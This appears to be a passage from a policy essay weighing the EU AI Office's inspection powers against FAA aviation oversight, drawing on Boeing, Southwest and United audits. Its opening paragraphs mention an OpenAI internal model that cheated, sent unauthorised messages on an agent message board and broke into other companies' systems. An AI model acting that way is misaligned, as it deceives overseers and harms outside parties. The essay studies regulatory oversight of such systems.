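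Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask for almost everything METR saw, and for several things METR didn't see. It can ask who noticed the problem in May, whom they told, and why OpenAI resumed testing so soon after the crash. It could also request the measurements from OpenAI's own review, which found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The company does not approve the questions beforehand and cannot delete inconvenient passages from its reply.

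The AI Office's weak point is interviews, because it has no express right to interview anyone about a model. METR, by comparison, talked to nine researchers. Fortune reported in July that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations, but interviews about models would probably require the company's consent. OpenAI willingly accepted METR's questions and might do the same for the AI Office, although employees may speak less freely to officials who can fine their employer.

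The AI Office could evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluating the internal model would be harder, because OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover it and would have to restore it for the tests. Restoring it would be risky, because it has already broken into other companies' systems, and evaluators might learn almost as much from the existing transcripts.

An inspector with aviation powers could have questioned the late-May team and the leaders of the July response separately, then compared their answers with the original messages between them. The inspector would also have had reason to come before early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server and wiped the first message board as a side effect. After that, reading what the agents had written there since May would have required a copy made before the rebuild.

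## Why access has not always been enough

Even an inspector with the powers used in aviation might have missed the warning signs at OpenAI. The US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, has repeatedly found that the agency's inspectors overlooked serious faults, or noticed them and let them continue.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an almost new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed past 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* traced the cause to Boeing's factory and reported that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were never found.

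In September 2023, workers there had opened the plug so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace damaged rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record listing the parts to put back and the signatures needed. The factory's tracking system included a reminder to write the record first, but nobody did. On the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts.

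The next day a quality inspector signed off the rivet repair. She told the NTSB that she had only checked that every step had a signature and had not looked at the aircraft. Because no removal record existed, nothing in the file showed that anyone had opened the plug.

Earlier in the same job, a contract mechanic had stamped the rivets as replaced after mistaking the aircraft for another one. Boeing's quality staff examined the rivets and wrote that they were "just painted over".

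Even investigators with full access could not establish who had closed the plug. They interviewed 17 people from the 737 production line, and Boeing's security cameras kept recordings for only 30 days.

### What the FAA found afterwards

The FAA then spent six weeks auditing 737 production. It told FLYING that the audit went beyond its standard inspection process (*FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues*). Axios reported that the audit found numerous problems (*Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds*, 2024).

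| Company | Checks | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Spirit AeroSystems | 13 | 6 | 7 |

FLYING reports six failures for Spirit, probably because it confused failures with passes. *FAA's 737 MAX audit fails more than a third of Boeing processes* (Bovenizer, 2024) reports that Boeing failed the check on the door plug. Inspectors also found vague instructions and technicians who seemed not to know how to do their work. The head of the FAA said the problems went beyond paperwork.

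### What three years of audits had missed

The FAA audited Boeing often before the accident. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) counts more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when FAA rules required 54. Over the same period, the FAA opened about 400 cases against Boeing, and Boeing disclosed nearly 700 more itself.

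Inspectors found plenty of faults but were much worse at choosing where to look and connecting what they found. They picked subjects according to their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom made unscheduled audits or worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could not see some tasks at all. The FAA's database recorded an audited process only if the inspector found a fault in it. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. At 100 audits a year, each covering one process, inspectors would have needed more than 68 years to cover them all.

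The plug was closed within about 90 minutes, so an inspector on the second shift would still have needed great luck to see it happen. Inspectors would have had a better chance of preventing the accident by noticing that Boeing's staff repeatedly failed to follow the removal procedure.

The FAA classes faults as isolated or systemic, and Boeing had to find the root cause only of the systemic ones. Over three years, inspectors recorded 107 faults in inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classed three as systemic. They classed one flaw in Boeing's work instructions as isolated, although staff used those instructions on every aircraft.

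The FAA also misread its own data. Since 2019 it had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, instead of leaving this to authorised Boeing employees. In August 2023 an FAA official proposed returning the task to Boeing, saying that quality was improving. Auditors analysed the official's figures and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by almost three since December 2020.

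Boeing already had a safety management system (SMS), which it had agreed to create in a 2015 settlement. The FAA audited the SMS once, in June 2021, and found no breaches. Boeing had introduced the system only six months earlier, so inspectors had little evidence of how well it worked. The FAA did not notice that Boeing kept faults found by its factory quality system out of the SMS.

After the accident, the FAA temporarily capped production at 38 aircraft a month (Michigan Public, 2025). The NTSB told the FAA to improve how it plans audits, tracks recurring faults and keeps old records. It did not ask for wider rights to enter factories or see documents, and neither did the Inspector General in any of 16 recommendations.

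### Southwest's used aircraft

Routine inspection exposed a problem at Southwest Airlines before it caused an accident. Between 2014 and 2018 the airline added 88 used aircraft, most of them from foreign airlines. The FAA must confirm that such aircraft meet US standards, but it delegates much of this work to designees, private specialists who act on its behalf.

Checking an aircraft normally takes three to four weeks. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), designees approved 71 of 88 aircraft on the same day a repair station inspected them. Designees told auditors they had relied on Southwest's summaries to meet the airline's schedule.

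In December 2017, FAA inspectors on routine surveillance of Southwest Airlines began finding maintenance documents that had not been translated into English and improper repairs. Southwest then searched its records and discovered 360 major repairs it had not known about. Overnight visual checks of 32 aircraft found nothing, but when mechanics thoroughly inspected 39 aircraft, they found 24 with repairs that were undocumented, did not meet the standards or could not be verified.

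The inspectors caught the problem before anyone was hurt, but not until three years after the first approvals. The 24 aircraft made more than 150,000 passenger flights in all, many of them before the problem was found. The FAA also let Southwest keep flying the aircraft it had not yet inspected, with a deadline of July 2020 to finish the inspections. But it took away the airline's right to make these checks alone, and FAA inspectors now take part each time Southwest adds an aircraft.

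### The airline's word on its own risks

FAA inspectors also knew that Southwest was giving pilots wrong figures for their aircraft's weight and balance, which affect takeoff and landing. Staff counted bags by hand and made mistakes in counting, loading and typing. Between March 2018 and July 2019 the airline recorded more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds (136 kg), the largest of nearly 7,000 pounds.

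Southwest argued that weight errors below 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA did not formally accept this argument, but it asked the airline to report only larger errors. The airline agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights and investigate the causes of errors, but inspectors did not check whether it did. The FAA eventually closed its investigation without a penalty. The errors were becoming less frequent but had continued for nearly two years.

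In another case, FAA inspectors had the right to request Southwest's risk assessment for a major change to pilot training, but they approved the change without asking for it. If they had asked, they would have learned that the airline had not made one.

The auditors interviewed 46 FAA staff who oversaw Southwest, and 28 raised concerns about its safety culture. One said that what the airline put on paper "never seems to get done the way they wrote it". Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with the remarks about its culture. The audit took those remarks from interviews, not from any measurement. FAA employees separately alleged that officials had knowingly let Southwest act unsafely, according to a letter from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures.

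### Inspecting United by video

More recent audits by the DOT Office of Inspector General show similar problems. In July 2025 it reported that the FAA had failed for more than four years to resolve a problem with how SkyWest, a regional airline, remotely approved aircraft to return to service after maintenance. FAA staff changes and delays in getting the airline's data slowed the work, and inspectors did not always recognise repeated faults.

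In February 2026 the Inspector General published an audit of the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines. A third of the positions in the responsible FAA office were vacant in July 2025. Broderick reports in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* that two inspectors covered the operation that maintains more than 2,000 engines, and that one of them was due to retire in 2026.

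FAA policy is to postpone an on-site inspection when there isn't enough staff or travel money. *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (Yamat, 2026) reports that inspectors said their managers had told them to inspect remotely instead. In 2024 the office did remotely about 40% of the maintenance inspections that were meant to be on site, according to *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon 'Virtual' Inspections* (Paddle Your Own Kanoo, 2026). Auditors read 33 of the resulting reports. In nearly half, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable", an answer meant for cases such as a de-icing check in summer.

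The FAA defended remote inspection as a way to keep surveillance going. That is reasonable for reading documents, but an inspection still counts as complete when its report leaves many questions unanswered. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, testimony to Congress for the Inspector General's office, Behm (2026) warned that the FAA's risk models do not account for this uncertainty. The models help decide where inspectors go next, so poor inspections may also skew the choice of later ones.

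Inspectors also struggled to get data from United's safety management system. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* attributes this to the airline's reluctance and to inspectors' lack of training. Some did not know they could ask for the records, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*. United said it works closely with the FAA every day and has long supported giving the agency the resources it needs. The FAA's 2024 review of United found no significant safety issues, but an office working under these conditions could easily have missed some.

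### Five causes and their equivalents in Brussels

| Cause | Aviation example | Equivalent risk for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inspectors | Two people for more than 2,000 United engines | Officials cannot read everything they may request |
| Remote inspection | Questions marked "not observable" | Officials normally see a model provider's work only through letters and remote connections |
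| Reliance on the company's staff and data | Southwest's own view of its loading errors | Developers run most of the tests of their models and assess their own adherence to their frameworks |
| Checking paperwork | The signature on the rivet repair | A complete approval file for the wrong version of a model |
| Weak follow-up | Four years without a solution at SkyWest | Replies to requests lead to no further check |

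The FAA could make up for the shortcomings of remote inspection by sending inspectors in person, but the AI Office has no right to do the same when it supervises a model.

Relying on a company's data is unavoidable and often useful. Boeing disclosed about 63% of the cases in the three years before the accident, and inspectors would not have found all of these themselves. Reliance becomes dangerous when the regulator also lets the company decide how serious its faults are, as the FAA largely did with Southwest's loading errors.

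Paper records can also be good evidence if inspectors know which ones should exist. Before relying on a new production process, a manufacturer should check an early part against every design requirement, which is called a first article inspection. Auditors found a complete inspection for only one of the 787's seven main fuselage sections, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. The FAA did not require its inspectors to read these records, and its manager for 787 production did not know that most were missing or incomplete.

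In the same way, the AI Office could list every version of a model that a developer's staff have used and look for versions without safeguard tests.

### How many people each authority has

| | FAA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Several thousand safety inspectors | 36 people in the unit for the most capable models in July 2026 |
| Companies | More than 8,800 operating certificates | Perhaps 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk, and many more providers of other models |
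| Outside help | Designees, including employees of the companies it oversees | A scientific panel of 60 and other appointed experts |

The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A staff of 36 gives the AI Office between two and seven people for each provider of the most capable models, which looks generous compared with the staffing for United's engines. But it would provide barely one person for each of the more than 30 companies that received formal requests in August. The 38 people the Office was recruiting in July would help, though some may already be among the 36.

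These ratios are only a rough guide. An FAA certificate may belong to an airline with a thousand aircraft or to a charter company with two, and the FAA's inspectors also oversee pilots, mechanics and repair stations. FAA inspectors can also draw on decades of manuals and accident reports, while the AI Office is still working out what a good inspection of an AI developer would involve.

Christoph warned in May that supervising more AI systems under the 2026 amendment would worsen the AI Office's shortage of resources, and that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most capable models. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

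When the Commission set out the AI Office's structure in 2024, it included a lead scientific adviser. One adviser can improve the choice of tests but cannot run many of them. The 60 panel members can do more, though most probably have other jobs. The panel also supports national authorities that ask for help, as Marcelin notes.

Southwest's used aircraft show the risk of relying on outside experts. Designees may charge the company whose aircraft they approve, and those working for Southwest hurried to meet its schedule. The FAA officials who supervised them considered them "the best we have", because local inspectors had not told the officials about the faults. Experts whom the Commission appoints should be under less pressure from the provider, but the AI Office would still need staff able to recognise a superficial evaluation.

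### More access or more people

Supporters of wider legal access can point out that hiring more staff would not give the AI Office the right to question an engineer about a model. The FAA learned in person that some of Boeing's technicians did not understand their work, and it probably would not have learned this by writing to Boeing.

Supporters of more staff can answer that the FAA already had these powers at Boeing, Southwest and United. It lacked training, people in the right places, a record of what it had already checked and the will to insist on corrections. If the AI Office gained a right of entry, the same 36 people would have to use it, and each visit would leave them less time to read what they can already demand.

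These cases are not a fair sample of inspections, because the Inspector General tends to examine companies after something has gone wrong. It chose United partly because of its incidents in 2024. The audits show that access can fail, but not how often, and they provide little evidence about the accidents that inspectors prevented. The passenger death on a Southwest flight in April 2018 was the first on a US airline in more than nine years. Airlines' own safety work and better aircraft probably explain much of that record, so it does not show how much inspections contributed.

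The cases support hiring and training officials before seeking new powers. Skilled officials could get much more from the AI Office's existing powers, just as a better-trained FAA inspector could have asked Southwest for the missing risk assessment. Hiring would also take less time than amending the AI Act again, though good candidates are scarce.

The cases do not show that the AI Office's current access would be enough if it had enough staff. Even a skilled official could rarely tell from records alone whether the officer at the hypothetical developer had read the test results before signing.
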